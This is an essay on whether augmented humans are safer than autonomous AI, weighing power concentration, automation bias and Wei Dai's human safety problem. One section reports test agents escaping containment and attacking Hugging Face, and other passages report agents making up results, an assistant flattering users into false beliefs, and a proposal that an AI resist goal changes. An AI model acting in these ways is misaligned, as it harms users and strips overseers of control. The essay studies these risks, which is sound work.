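# Objections that augmented humans are no safer than autonomous AI

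## What augmentation means and what the objections claim

In AI safety debates, augmentation means using AI tools, brain interfaces or biology to make people more capable while they keep choosing the goals. Autonomous AI, by contrast, plans and acts towards a goal without a person deciding each step. Some people who fear what very capable AI might do would rather give humans the same ability, since a person at least starts out with human values. Critics answer that this only moves the danger. People may have bad motives or poor judgement, the advantage may go to a few of them, and the AI may do all the thinking that matters while a person just approves its decisions.

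The hope goes back to the early decades of computing. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) reported logging his own working hours in 1957. He found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting ready to think, which meant tasks like looking things up, plotting graphs and converting other people's measurements into comparable form. He proposed to hand that work to computers. People would set the goals and judge the results, "at least in the early years". He expected machines to outdo the human brain at most things eventually, and said the partnership might last 10 years or 500. In *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect*, the engineer Douglas Engelbart (1963) gave the aim its classic wording: to increase a person's ability to approach a complex problem, understand it as far as they need to, and solve it.

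### From tool to agent

Most real arrangements combine augmentation and autonomous AI to some degree, so it helps to treat the two as ends of a scale. Engineers have long used such scales. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to the ten levels of automation that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for the remote operation of undersea equipment, and the familiar levels of driving automation are another example. For AI agents, the framework adopts the scale in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which grades an agent by the role that remains for its user.

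The paper illustrates the five roles by applying them to the same agent, with the same tools and the same request for an account of how generative AI has affected the American economy since 2022. An *operator* decides what to search for and read, and the agent offers search terms, summaries and bits of code. A *collaborator* splits the work with the agent and can take over any part of it. A *consultant* comments on the agent's plans and drafts but may be unable to control it directly. An *approver* gets a message only when the agent needs a password or a signature. An *observer* can only read the log and press an emergency off-switch.

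Augmentation as its defenders mean it covers the operator and the collaborator, while the observer's agent is autonomous AI. Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, put the far end further out still, at AI that can develop its own objectives with no responsible human oversight. (The labels do not carry over from paper to paper. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) also lists a scale on which the AI is the consultant and a human calls it in.)

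The consultant and the approver are the hard cases. Each is a human in the loop, meaning a person who must approve, or can change, what an automated system decides. The term covers both a user who sends the whole plan back for rewriting and one who clicks "yes" forty times a day. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent that needs only one simple approval to do something risky poses much the same risk as one that needs no approval. Licklider saw this pattern in the control systems of his day. He wrote of "humanly extended machines", whose operators mostly do what engineers could not automate and are there "more to help than to be helped".

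### Three kinds of augmentation

The most familiar kind of augmentation is AI tools and assistants, such as chatbots, coding assistants, and programs that suggest a diagnosis to a doctor or a portfolio to a saver. In *AI as IA*, Erler and Müller (2025) hesitate to call these enhancements. A calculator helps a person get the right product without making them better at multiplication, and an AI adviser may likewise improve a person's decision without making them better at deciding. Erler and Müller use the wider term "intellectual augmentation" for anything that improves a person's decisions or mental performance, and keep "enhancement" for what changes the person's own functioning.

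Brain-computer interfaces connect a brain directly to a machine. Some use surgically implanted electrodes, while others read activity from outside the skull, which is less precise but also less risky. People with paralysis have used them to control tablets, wheelchairs and artificial limbs, and two-way devices can also stimulate the brain. Where an interface falls on the scale depends on the machine it connects to. A person who moves a cursor by thought is an operator, but a soldier who directs a swarm of semi-autonomous drones by thought, one of the military uses that Erler and Müller mention, may be closer to an approver, even though the connection is just as direct.

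Biological enhancement would raise human intelligence itself, for instance by genetic methods. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* sets the goal of creating many people seven standard deviations above the mean in cognitive ability, a level expected by chance in about one in a trillion births. No machine acts for such a person, so this kind of augmentation lies at the human end of the scale or outside it.

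### Alignment and its narrower sense

Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend, or what is good. Suppose a courier firm tells its software to maximise the number of parcels marked "delivered" by noon, and the software starts marking parcels that are still in the van. The software is misaligned even though it did what the instruction literally asked, because the firm wanted the parcels to be delivered.

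Intent alignment is a narrower aim. *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (Christiano, 2018) defines an aligned AI as one that "is trying to do what H wants it to do", where H is the person operating it. In his example, an assistant buys apples because it believes H likes them, but H prefers oranges. The assistant has made a mistake but is still aligned in this sense, because it was trying to get H what H wanted. Better information about fruit would make it a better assistant without making it more aligned.

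The narrow definition does not require H to want anything decent. An AI that helps a burglar choose a house to rob, because the burglar asked, is intent-aligned with the burglar. This matters a lot for augmentation, because intent alignment is what makes an AI a dependable extension of its user, and such an AI serves the user's aims without changing them.

### The three objections

One objection is that augmented people are unsafe because they keep their malice, haste and bad judgement, and can do more damage with them. Uplift is the usual term for the increase in what a person can do, for good or harm, with AI help. Wei Dai, a writer on AI safety, uses "human safety problem" for the ways human values and judgement may fail under new power, in new situations or through manipulation. These failures can affect well-meaning people too.

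*Augmentation concentrates power in a few hands.* Whoever controls the best augmentation gains an advantage over everyone else and may use it to stay ahead permanently. The extreme case is a takeover, in which an AI system, a person or a small group seizes lasting control over a society or the world. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, lists takeover by whoever controls a superintelligent AI as a separate danger from takeover by the AI itself. The risk depends largely on who controls the frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Releasing a model as open-weight, so that anyone can download and run its trained parameters, reduces the owner's control but also leaves the owner unable to refuse dangerous customers.

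*The human's part is nominal.* The AI frames the question, weighs the options and recommends an answer, and a person who cannot really judge the answer accepts it, so any fault in the AI comes through just as it would without the person. Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. *Defining AI Agents* warns of over-reliance even at the lowest level of autonomy, where the user is supposed to be steering. A common remedy is a human oversight mandate, a legal or organisational rule that a person must review an automated decision. If the reviewer has no real control, the rule may produce what the anthropologist Madeleine Elish named a moral crumple zone, a human operator who is blamed for a system he or she barely controlled.

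These objections apply with different force to different kinds of augmentation. Doubts about people apply to every kind, and perhaps most of all to biological augmentation. A company can train its assistant to refuse requests for help with a poison, but nobody can build that refusal into a gifted chemist. The worry about concentration also applies to every kind, though access is limited by ownership of the model for AI assistants and by the price of surgery or treatment for the others. *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), a defence of raising human intelligence, accepts this worry to the extent of making wide availability a condition, since a minority with sole access could escape the rules that bind everyone else.

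Unlike the other objections, the charge that the human's part is nominal applies more to some kinds of augmentation than to others. It applies fully to AI tools. It applies to brain interfaces only to the extent that an AI interprets the signals or acts on them, and it hardly applies to biological enhancement, where there is no AI to defer to. Someone who favours genetic enhancement over chatbots therefore has one fewer objection to answer. Erler and Müller find a similar division among smaller worries: the decline of a person's own judgement is mainly a risk of advisers that reason for him, whereas interference with the mind itself is mainly a risk of devices that alter the brain.

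### A strong claim and a weak one

Critics of augmentation make two claims. The strong claim is that augmented humans are no safer than autonomous AI, and the weak claim is that they are less safe than advocates promise. A wave of AI-assisted fraud would do much to establish the weak claim but little to establish the strong one, because a world of better-equipped fraudsters may still be much safer than a world with a powerful agent pursuing its own aims.

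The strong claim compares augmented humans with autonomous AI, and a fair comparison holds capability fixed. An accountant with a chatbot would look harmless beside an imagined superintelligence, but that result would reflect the gap in their capabilities and wouldn't show which of them ought to be doing the work. AI tools allow a fairer comparison because, as Feng and colleagues argue, developers can choose autonomy separately from capability, so the same model can wait for orders or run unattended.

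Holding the model fixed does not hold the results fixed. If an unattended agent finishes in an hour what the same model finishes in a day with a person checking each step, the supervised version is safer partly because it gets less done, and a competitor will be tempted to drop the checks. One could instead give the supervised pair a stronger model until its output matches the agent's. But then the machine does a larger share of the work and the person understands less of it, so the objection that the human's role is nominal is strongest here. A defender of augmentation should say which comparison they mean. Biological enhancement has no shared model to hold fixed, so the best one can do is compare what a person and a machine could each bring about.

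### A ledger of risks

A table of invented numbers shows how the strong claim could be true even if augmentation protects against machines with their own goals as well as its defenders say. Each number is the chance in 100 that an arrangement ends in disaster from a given cause, assuming all the arrangements are equally capable. Each disaster is counted once, under its main cause.

| Main cause of the disaster (invented figures) | Autonomous AI | Augmentation |
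|---|---|---|
| Goals nobody chose | 10 | 3 |
| Misuse | 3 | 6 |
| Seizure of power by an operator | 4 | 7 |
| Unnoticed error | 3 | 4 |
| **Total** | **20** | **20** |

Under augmentation, the danger from goals nobody chose falls by 7, because people decide what to aim at and can stop a plan that looks wrong. Some danger remains because the tools may have faults. Misuse rises by 3 because more people get more uplift, and seizure of power rises by 3 because particular people with ambitions now control the ability. Error rises by 1, assuming people check less once they trust the tool. These increases add up to 7, so augmentation shifts the risk without reducing the total.

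These categories are close to those in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper that sorts harms into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks (roughly, those that arise from interactions among many people and systems). The paper would probably put the error row lower, since it expects ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, to make severe harm from mistakes much less likely than harm from misuse or misalignment. The opposite column, on autonomous agents, can be expected to be bad because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), people have less chance to step in before a failure does harm when an agent acts by itself.

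The rows are also not independent. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, because an AI that reliably serves its user will also serve a malicious one. They add that some approaches to alignment could in principle reduce the risk of misalignment without raising the risk of misuse. If they are right about current techniques, the fall from 10 to 3 and the rise from 3 to 6 may have the same cause.

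That link also constrains the critics. Someone who thinks the human is involved in name only should say that augmentation changes nothing and copy the left-hand column into the right, giving 10, 3, 4 and 3, which again makes 20. Someone who thinks the people are the problem also gets to 20, but by assuming obedient machines and dangerous users. Adding the worst entry from each story gives 10, 6, 7 and 4, or 27, but that total requires machines that both ignore their users' wishes and carry them out faithfully. Some cases could fit the first story and others the second, but both charges can't hold at full strength together.

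Because the totals are tied at 20, a defender of augmentation can in principle refute the strong claim by showing that just one right-hand entry is too high. If misuse and seizure of power stayed at their left-hand values of 3 and 4, for example, augmentation's total would be 14. The weak claim could still hold, since 14 is nearly three times the total of a promoter who had promised 5. A defender may also object to adding the entries at all, on the ground that a human tyrant is a lesser disaster than a machine indifferent to everyone, in which case equal totals would not mean equal danger.

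Correcting the error row alone would lower augmentation's total of 20 by at most 4 points. Misuse and seizure of power account for 13, so a defender of augmentation has to lower those entries, by showing either that access can be wide without arming malicious people or that the most capable people will stay answerable to everyone else. The defender also has to justify the 3 in the top row. If the person in charge only signs off, that figure rises back towards 10 and augmentation loses its main advantage.

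## The case that augmented humans are safer

The case that a very capable person is safer than an equally capable machine rests on three beliefs about people. The first is that human values are roughly known and vary within a familiar range. The second is that people are slow and mortal, answer to the law, and need other people's help to do anything large. The third is that a person who directs the work can stop it at any step.

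This argument doesn't require people to be good. Humanity has thousands of years of practice at handling dangerous people but very little at handling dangerous software. A bank, for example, can employ cashiers without assuming they are honest, because it knows roughly what tempts them, counts the till every evening, and can call the police.

### Familiar minds

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, best known for predicting that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, make the firmest claim about values, which is that humans come "pre-aligned" in a way that AIs do not. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, their book's website, they argue that a person with enhanced intelligence would still have essentially the same brain architecture and emotions as everyone else, and that the smartest people alive today have the same basic prosocial motives as other people.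 They think an AI, even one trained to sound like a person, differs enormously from people in how it thinks and what motivates it.

Some proponents of human augmentation want smarter humans to solve the alignment problem. They compare humanity's position to that of the alchemists, who could not tell whether they had a recipe for gold or only felt that they did. Humanity survived the alchemists' mistakes but might not survive a mistaken theory of how to align a superintelligence. Researchers one or two steps beyond Einstein or John von Neumann might catch themselves rationalising, and might learn to expect an idea to work only when it does.

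Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect augmented humans to keep pace with AI. In *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, on the same site, they compare the attempt to building a cyborg horse with 1908 technology to compete with the Model T. They are no more hopeful about brain interfaces, because a screen already gets information into a brain quite well, and scientists would need to know far more about how brains store skills to load one directly. Enhanced researchers would also need years or decades for their work, so the plan starts with shutting down frontier AI development.

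The resulting claim of safety covers only people who are visibly altruistic at the outset, whose intelligence rises slowly, and who work in an institution with well-designed incentives. Even then, Yudkowsky and Soares think it entirely reasonable to worry about a power grab. The claim also gives little reassurance about augmenting people with AI tools, because the tool doesn't start out aligned even if the person does, and the stronger the tool, the more its alignment matters.

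### Slow bodies and other people

Slowness makes augmented humans safer regardless of their values. In the online discussion *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence*, a contributor whose company works on gene editing says that genetically engineered people could be very, very smart but couldn't make a million copies of themselves in a few hours. He worries more about uploads, which are human minds run as software. An upload would presumably start with the values of the person it came from, but it could copy itself like any other program, so any safety advantage the gene-edited person has over the upload comes from having a body. Enhanced children would also take a couple of decades to grow up, which gives everyone else some time to see how they are turning out.

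Mortality also limits augmented humans. A dictator ages and his rivals prepare for his death, whereas a program has no natural lifespan. Dependence on other people may matter even more. A general who orders a massacre needs soldiers, who may refuse to carry it out or tell others about it, and an embezzler usually needs a bank to move the money, where staff may do the same.

In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on human intelligence amplification (HIA), gives the social half of this argument. He says that societies usually work by having strong moral majorities regulate the people who deviate. If nearly everyone is enhanced, the majority gets better at regulating deviators, who also get better at deviating.

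He expects extra intelligence to help people with good aims more than people with bad ones, because harm takes less understanding than help. Anyone with a knife can cut into a patient, but a surgeon has to know where to cut, how, and what to do afterwards. Someone who only wants a large effect can also keep trying until something works, whereas a few good projects, such as building the first superintelligent AI safely, may allow only one attempt and so need a lot of thought beforehand. This argument is plausible for easy harms, but others, such as setting up a lasting dictatorship, take plenty of planning, and extra intelligence would enable some people to carry them out who could not before.

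### The reversal test

In his shortest argument, Benson-Tilsen says that making humanity less intelligent would not reduce existential risk, and that the present level of intelligence is unlikely to be the best one for keeping that risk low. He concludes that raising intelligence would probably reduce the risk. This is an application of the reversal test, which the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord devised to identify when people favour the present state of things merely because it is the present state.

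If risk changes at all with average intelligence around humanity's current level, then either raising or lowering intelligence would reduce risk. Someone who denies that lowering it would help must either accept that raising it would, or claim that humanity is at a level where a change in either direction would increase risk. Benson-Tilsen challenges critics to explain why that level would be the current one.

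He says himself that the argument is "not actually a proof", and it is open to several objections. A humanity not intelligent enough to build advanced AI would face no risk from it, so the answer to his opening question may well be yes. A dip in risk around the present range of ability is not absurd either, because people have designed courts, passwords, exams and police forces for that range. The slope also describes only small steps. Risk could fall at first and rise later, and seven standard deviations, the goal in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, is not a small step. The graph also moves everyone together, which fits universal enhancement but is a poor model of a few hundred enhanced people.

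The test also falls short of the strong claim because it compares more intelligent humans with present humans, while the strong claim compares augmented humans with autonomous AI. To reach the strong claim, a defender has to add the premise that today's world is safer than one with powerful autonomous AI. Most people who fear AI would readily accept this premise, but the argument then depends mostly on it.

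Benson-Tilsen gives reasons why the risk might fall. If millions of geniuses were already curing cancer, people would have less motive to risk building a superhuman machine, and less public excuse for it. Smarter heads of AI laboratories might recognize the danger in what they are building sooner, though he acknowledges that very smart people can also talk themselves into false beliefs.

Many of the new geniuses might build AI themselves. Benson-Tilsen calls this objection valid, but answers that a society which steers its brightest people into dangerous work has a very hard problem, and that solving it may take more brainpower. That reasoning would justify almost any increase in intelligence, however much damage it did along the way, so it should persuade only those who expect the help to arrive before the harm. He admits exceptions to his general rule that empowering people is good, such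 as people who sell cigarettes and leaded petrol, and leaves the fuller case against enhancement to a second part.

### Whether values survive the increase

The arguments so far depend on people staying aligned as their intelligence grows. A commenter on *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* objects that this is the hard problem of alignment again. It isn't obvious how to scale up a mind, even a human one, while keeping its preferences fixed.

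A commenter who signs as jdp presses the point on Soares himself, in a reply to *AI as a science and three obstacles to alignment strategies*. Soares distrusts neural networks partly because nobody can take them apart and verify how they work. Nobody can do that with a brain either, so by the same standard, jdp argues, he ought to be frightened of people with IQs above 300 who still have normal status drives and animal instincts. (This is a complaint about consistency, and jdp is no enemy of machines. The same comment defends neural networks as fairly robust.)

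One reply is that people trust one another from experience, without needing to inspect anything. Patients rely on surgeons' track records and on surgeons being made much like everyone else. But probably nobody has experience with a person seven standard deviations above the mean, which is an IQ of about 205 on the usual scale. Only one birth in a trillion would reach that level, and far fewer people than that have ever lived.

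The gene-editing contributor to *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence* sees little to worry about, in mental health for instance, while enhanced people stay near the normal human distribution. But he suspects that supporting an IQ of even 300 or so would require changing other aspects of human nature. This is an awkward concession, because the reason for trusting enhanced people was that their human nature would be unchanged.

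Yudkowsky and Soares avoid most of this by limiting how far augmentation goes. On If Anyone Builds It, they ask only for researchers bright enough to design an aligned superintelligence, not superintelligent themselves. *Aligning Superintelligent Humans* argues more boldly that because people can observe their own minds, they can have much more control over how their values drift than AI laboratories will have over future AIs, and that this self-understanding should grow with intelligence. The essay concedes that people don't typically try to control this drift.

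However, introspection might not keep a person's values stable. A clever person might examine their values, decide they were mistaken, and sincerely abandon them. Another contributor to the same online discussion imagines such a person failing to persuade less intelligent people to adopt the new values, and deceiving them instead. The gene-editing contributor has the simpler worry that smarter people are better at getting what they want, including by manipulating others. He thinks editing might slightly reduce the worst sociopathic tendencies, but the genetics of personality is complicated and researchers would need larger samples to find the right genes.

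Nobody has enhanced anyone to these levels, so there is no direct evidence on either side. Enhancing people in small steps, with a long wait after each to see how they turn out, would provide some, but the evidence would be weaker for the next step than for the one just taken.

### An attack that nobody ordered

An incident in July 2026 provides evidence of the risks of autonomous AI. AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and OpenAI took about a week to find out. In its August 2026 technical report, OpenAI describes the models' actions as an unintended by-product of their attempts to solve a cybersecurity test. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a study for the research organisation METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that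 some 700 agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their task.

This is almost purely an example of the top row of the ledger. The people involved had set a legitimate task, and no thief or would-be tyrant was giving the orders. If the same models had been tools that waited for a person at each step, someone would have had to approve the attack on another company.

The incident was not isolated. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which the big AI companies' agents went against what their users wanted, escaped from a test or made up results. This count doesn't give a rate, because it doesn't include how often agents behaved well. In this incident, OpenAI had also switched off safeguards that it uses in its products, and the model behind most of the attack was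 a prototype that it did not mean to release. The incident is therefore good evidence that autonomy has dangers of its own, but a poor guide to how often ordinary customers will encounter them. It also can't show that augmentation is safe.

The essay Keep The Future Human asks for guarantees that limit what autonomous systems can do, each stated as a probability with a reason to believe it. One example is a formal proof that a human can shut the system down. A tool that does nothing until its user acts already has much of this protection without such a proof.

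An engineer can test an AI ten thousand times, restore last week's version or delete it, but no decent society would let anyone do the equivalent to an enhanced person.

### Where the objections strike

Different kinds of augmentation therefore offer different protections. A gene-edited person has a human mind and lives at a human pace, but nobody can reverse the enhancement. Someone with an AI assistant can switch it off at any moment, but no longer works at a human pace and may need far fewer human helpers.

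Critics who say that people are unsafe dispute the belief about values. They can agree that human motives are familiar but point out that these include cruelty, vanity and self-deception. They can add that most of what we know about human motives comes from people with ordinary amounts of power. A defender then needs evidence that decent motives persist as ability grows.

The worry about concentrated power challenges the belief that people depend on others and answer to the law. Soldiers and clerks who might refuse an order can't restrain a ruler whose machines do their work, and the law only weakly restrains someone who can rewrite it. A defender of augmentation who loses this point can still argue that a human ruler would be better than an unaligned AI, but that is a much less attractive promise.

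The objection that the human's role is nominal concerns the power to stop the AI, and it can hold even if the off-switch works. For example, in late June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's on-call staff traced suspicious activity to an earlier run of the same cybersecurity test. They could have ended the run but advised that there was no need.

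## The objection that people are themselves unsafe

In December 2018 Wei Dai published two short posts arguing that AI designers should not start by assuming that humans are safe. Some plans for safe AI start with a team of humans they assume is safe, add an AI the team has trained, argue that the enlarged team is still safe, and repeat with a stronger AI. If the original humans are unsafe, the problem carries through every later step.

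Dai was writing about alignment, not augmentation, and he suggested in a comment that aligned AI could make the future worse than increasing human intelligence would. But much of today's augmentation is an AI helping a person get what they want, which is the arrangement that worried him. Defenders of augmentation trust human motives because those motives are familiar, but Dai doubts they will stay familiar once people's circumstances change completely.

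### Values from a narrow world

His argument uses two ideas from machine learning. Distributional shift is a difference between the data a system learned from and the data it later processes. For example, a program trained to recognise cows from photographs of cows in fields may learn to look for grass, and then fail to recognise a cow on a beach. An adversarial example is an input designed to make a system fail. Given a picture x that the program labels correctly, an attacker searches for a change d, too small for a person to see, that makes the program mislabel x + d.

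Dai thinks human values probably have both weaknesses. People acquired their feelings about fairness, loyalty and killing in a limited range of situations. He used to think of human failures as something like software bugs, which turn up in rare cases, but he came to suspect that people behave sensibly only in a small region of possible situations and often behave badly outside it.

An aligned AI could take its user out of that region just by doing what he asks. Someone who rises from clerk to minister over thirty years has time to get used to each new power, and colleagues have time to object. An AI might give its user as much power in a month, before his moral development could catch up. It might also invent entertainments that he can't resist, or produce a wrong but extremely persuasive argument while sincerely trying to help him think about ethics.

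Dai adds that an AI trying to learn what people most want could in effect be searching for adversarial examples. Suppose a user would judge 990 out of 1,000 possible plans correctly and wildly overrate the other 10. A friend who suggests three plans at random will include an overrated one about 3 per cent of the time. An assistant that searches all 1,000 and offers the one the user would rate highest will pick an overrated one almost every time. The search alone makes the mistake common, even though the assistant means well and the user's judgement is no worse than before.

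Other people's AIs may also distort a person's views on purpose, and Dai expects attackers to have the advantage. An attacking AI can learn from every attempt by checking whether the person's opinion has changed, while a defending AI has to distinguish manipulation from useful information, and nobody has a clear test for that. The person could refuse all outside contact, including contact with friends who may be repeating what an AI told them, but would then lose conversations that might improve their own views. People who think they might be wrong are the most exposed, because a fanatic who is sure he needs no improvement loses little by cutting off contact.

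### The creatures in the game

Dai described moral reflection as one of the safety mechanisms humans already have. A commenter called cousin_it replied that reflection is the dangerous part and instinct is the safety check. Someone may conclude from a grand theory of society that he should kill a whole class of people to bring about a golden age, even though he feels instinctively that this is wrong.

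Dai answered with an example in which someone playing a game on a very powerful computer discovers that it has accidentally evolved a species of seemingly sentient creatures. Many people's instinct would probably be that the player may not switch it off, since that looks like killing. If the player saves the game first, switching it off seems more like putting the creatures to sleep, unless the player never intends to resume. In other versions of the example, the player can't save the game but could recreate the same creatures from a pseudorandom seed, the starting number that fixes everything in the game that looks like chance. Identical creatures may also exist in other copies of the game around the galaxy, some of which will run for ever, or in a second copy on the same computer.

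Human instincts about killing come from experience with beings that exist once and can't be paused. They give little guidance on whether a population in a saved file that nobody will open is asleep or dead, or whether deleting one of two identical populations harms anyone. Leaving the game on isn't a safe choice either, because if switching it off is permissible, the computer may be using resources that could create more value elsewhere. An AI that serves the player can carry out any of these choices, but its obedience doesn't make the choice good.

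Another commenter asked how a person's values could be wrong about such a case, since there seems to be nothing else to check them against. He also doubted that values give random answers in alien situations, because he would expect to be indifferent between two outcomes he couldn't understand at all. Dai partly agreed, saying that people apply their values to a mental model of the world and can't evaluate a situation they can't model. He still thought some values are more arbitrary than others, and gave the example of a value someone has only because a cosmic ray hit his brain.

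This concession makes the argument less alarming for situations that nobody understands, because a confused person may hesitate. It does not help when people wrongly think they understand a situation, as happens with a persuasive ideology.

### Checks, training and the person served

Dai agreed with cousin_it that reflection often goes wrong, and concluded that instinct and explicit reasoning should check each other. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, was more optimistic about explicit reasoning, which he thought should be able to detect when a person is facing something like an adversarial example. Dai replied that both checks can fail at once when someone wants to believe something, or one can produce such confidence that it overrides the other. He suggested Nazism and cults as cases in which human persuaders got past both checks, and he expects a more powerful persuader to do so more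 often. Shah agreed on balance, but pointed out that explicit reasoning has worked well in environments very unlike the one humans evolved in, whereas image classifiers fail on pictures almost identical to those they were trained on.

Shah also hoped that training could make the humans who supervise AI safer. Each AI would have its own highly trained supervisor, and would learn from that person to consider whether humanity is ready for a technology before handing it over. Dai objected that the supervisors would also have to stop everyone else from running an AI without the same training, and that such a position carries a high risk of corruption. Shah agreed that this could be a problem but wasn't sure it ruled the idea out.

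Dai's worry bears directly on Paul Christiano's definition of intent alignment. Christiano replied that Shah's proposal had conflated two human roles, training the system and using it. He usually pictures the trainer as someone like a Google engineer and the user as someone like a visitor to Google's website. A company can select and train its engineers, but it can't substitute them for its customers, because the AI is meant to help the customers get what *they* want.

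For the users, Christiano suggested research into what corrupts people's values, AI that is better at helping people clarify what they want, and safer default settings in products that could manipulate them. He accepted that people behave badly on some inputs, and he and Dai differed mainly over how important and tractable the problem is compared with others. His distinction weakens the case for augmentation, though, because the person being augmented is the user, whom nobody gets to train.

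A company can still restrict what its AI will do. Dai noted that Google's assistant would presumably refuse to tell a customer how to hack into a bank, even though it was meant to serve her. Such refusals protect against some unsafe users, but they give the company some of the control that augmentation was supposed to leave with the person.

### Idealised humans

Dai's own proposal was for an AI to take as its final goal whatever a group of idealised humans would want after long reflection. An idealised human might be a simulation of a person's whole brain, living in a familiar and supportive virtual environment with other simulated people. Nobody outside could manipulate them, and they would not face strange situations before they were ready.

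Shah's first reaction was that he would often trust real people more than idealised humans, because real people have experienced the things they are judging. For example, the journalist Christopher Hitchens defended waterboarding as an interrogation technique but quickly changed his mind after trying it himself. Christiano and Dai replied that idealised humans could also choose to have an experience, and when to have it, if they thought it would improve their judgement. Shah then withdrew the objection.

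Simulating these idealised humans would take far too much computing power, so Dai added a shortcut. The designers would give the AI a hint that, for now, it can best serve the idealised humans by learning from real ones. If the real humans later became corrupt, the AI might by then be powerful enough to work out what the idealised humans would want without relying on the real ones.

Dai accepted that, under his proposal, the AI should resist any attempt by real humans to change its final goal, since they might be corrupt in ways it can't yet detect. This removes the protection that defenders of augmentation value most, because if the designers got the idealisation wrong, the AI couldn't tell the people who noticed from people who had become corrupt. Dai's proposal is therefore better than augmentation only if engineers can specify the goal more reliably than people can keep their judgement,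 and in 2018 he was pessimistic about anyone working out such ideas in time.

He restated the problem on 9 November 2025 in *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, a list of dangers he had spent years trying to make clear to others. One entry now reads "Power corrupts (or reveals)". The words in brackets make the objection harder to answer. Sheltering people from power or giving it to them slowly should help if power corrupts them, but if it reveals faults they already had, shelter only postpones the discovery, and an idealised human may have the same faults as the original. The list also includes the possibility that human morality is largely a product of competition for status, which has amplified random parts of what people care about.

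A commenter on the list argued that a problem probably won't cause a catastrophe if it has been around for years without anyone clearly explaining how it would. This is a reasonable challenge to Dai's points about space colonies and simulated minds. It applies less to manipulation, intended or not, because researchers can already look for it.

### Claude's conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for disempowerment in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from 12 to 19 December 2025. They count a person as disempowered to the extent that his beliefs are inaccurate, his value judgements are not authentically his own, or his actions don't fit his values. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic.

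A transcript rarely shows what someone's values are, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for harm. They rated a case as severe for beliefs if Claude confirmed a delusion or made up information, and as severe for values if the user systematically handed over moral judgement. They also looked for signs of actual harm, such as a user acting on a false belief or saying he regretted taking Claude's advice.

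| Share of conversations | Beliefs | Value judgements | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe potential for distortion | 0.076% | between 0.01% and 0.1% | between 0.01% and 0.1% |
| Signs that distortion occurred | 0.048% | none found | 0.018% |

These rates are low, but Sharma and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1 per cent of those on software development, which made up about 40 per cent of all use.

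When Claude distorted people's beliefs, it usually did so by agreeing with them, and it rarely made things up. Some users described technical glitches or chance meetings as evidence of a plot against them, and Claude replied with words like "CONFIRMED". Most people who acted on such beliefs kept believing them. Users who sent a partner or relative a message Claude had drafted were more likely to regret it, and some said "it wasn't me".

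In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs-up more often than average. This is close to what Dai feared from a helpful AI, since a company that trains its assistant on such ratings may be rewarding it for flattery. The researchers tested one of the models that Anthropic uses to score answers in training and found that it did little to encourage or discourage the problem. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) further conclude in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that exchanges that feel helpful can weaken the scepticism people need to supervise AI.

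The potential for distortion in the rated sample also rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't tell whether this was because the models changed, the users changed, or different users started leaving ratings.

The figures warrant caution for several reasons. They cover only one company's product, and they come from single conversations, so they miss anyone who later regretted Claude's advice and never said so. An AI model did the grading. More than 95 per cent of its grades were within one level of a human's, but there were only four levels, so a "moderate" would count as close to a "severe". The figures also include no comparison with what people's friends, who flatter too, would have told them. *Disempowerment patterns*, Anthropic's summary of the research, stresses that the influence is helpful in the vast majority of cases.

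The study supports Dai on beliefs much more than on values. Finding no distorted value judgements in the main sample is weak evidence that there were none, because the method depends on users recognising the harm within the same conversation. The method also measures how far people move from values they already have. Dai's player, wondering whether to delete a saved world, may have no settled values on the question, in which case a transcript couldn't show him departing from them.

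### Cleverer but no wiser

Genetic enhancement involves no flattering assistant, but it may have problems of its own. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen lists every reason he can think of why human intelligence amplification, which he favours, might increase the risk from advanced AI. He warns that he does not believe many of these reasons as he presents them, though some give him "real pause".

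One objection is that enhancement could make people more capable without making them wiser. A three-year-old who suddenly gained an adult's strength wouldn't do much harm if the child also gained an adult's self-control, but the strength alone would be a disaster. Enhancement may well be unbalanced in this way because developers can only aim at what they can measure, and there are good tests of IQ but no comparable test of wisdom.

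Another worry is that dangerous activities might speed up more than others. Dai made a similar point about aligned AI in 2018. He imagined a world without nuclear weapons in which someone builds an AI that is excellent at designing them and only slightly better than humans at everything else. If more than one country has this AI, the weapons will arrive sooner relative to all other progress, even if everyone would prefer them not to exist and the AI obeys its users perfectly.

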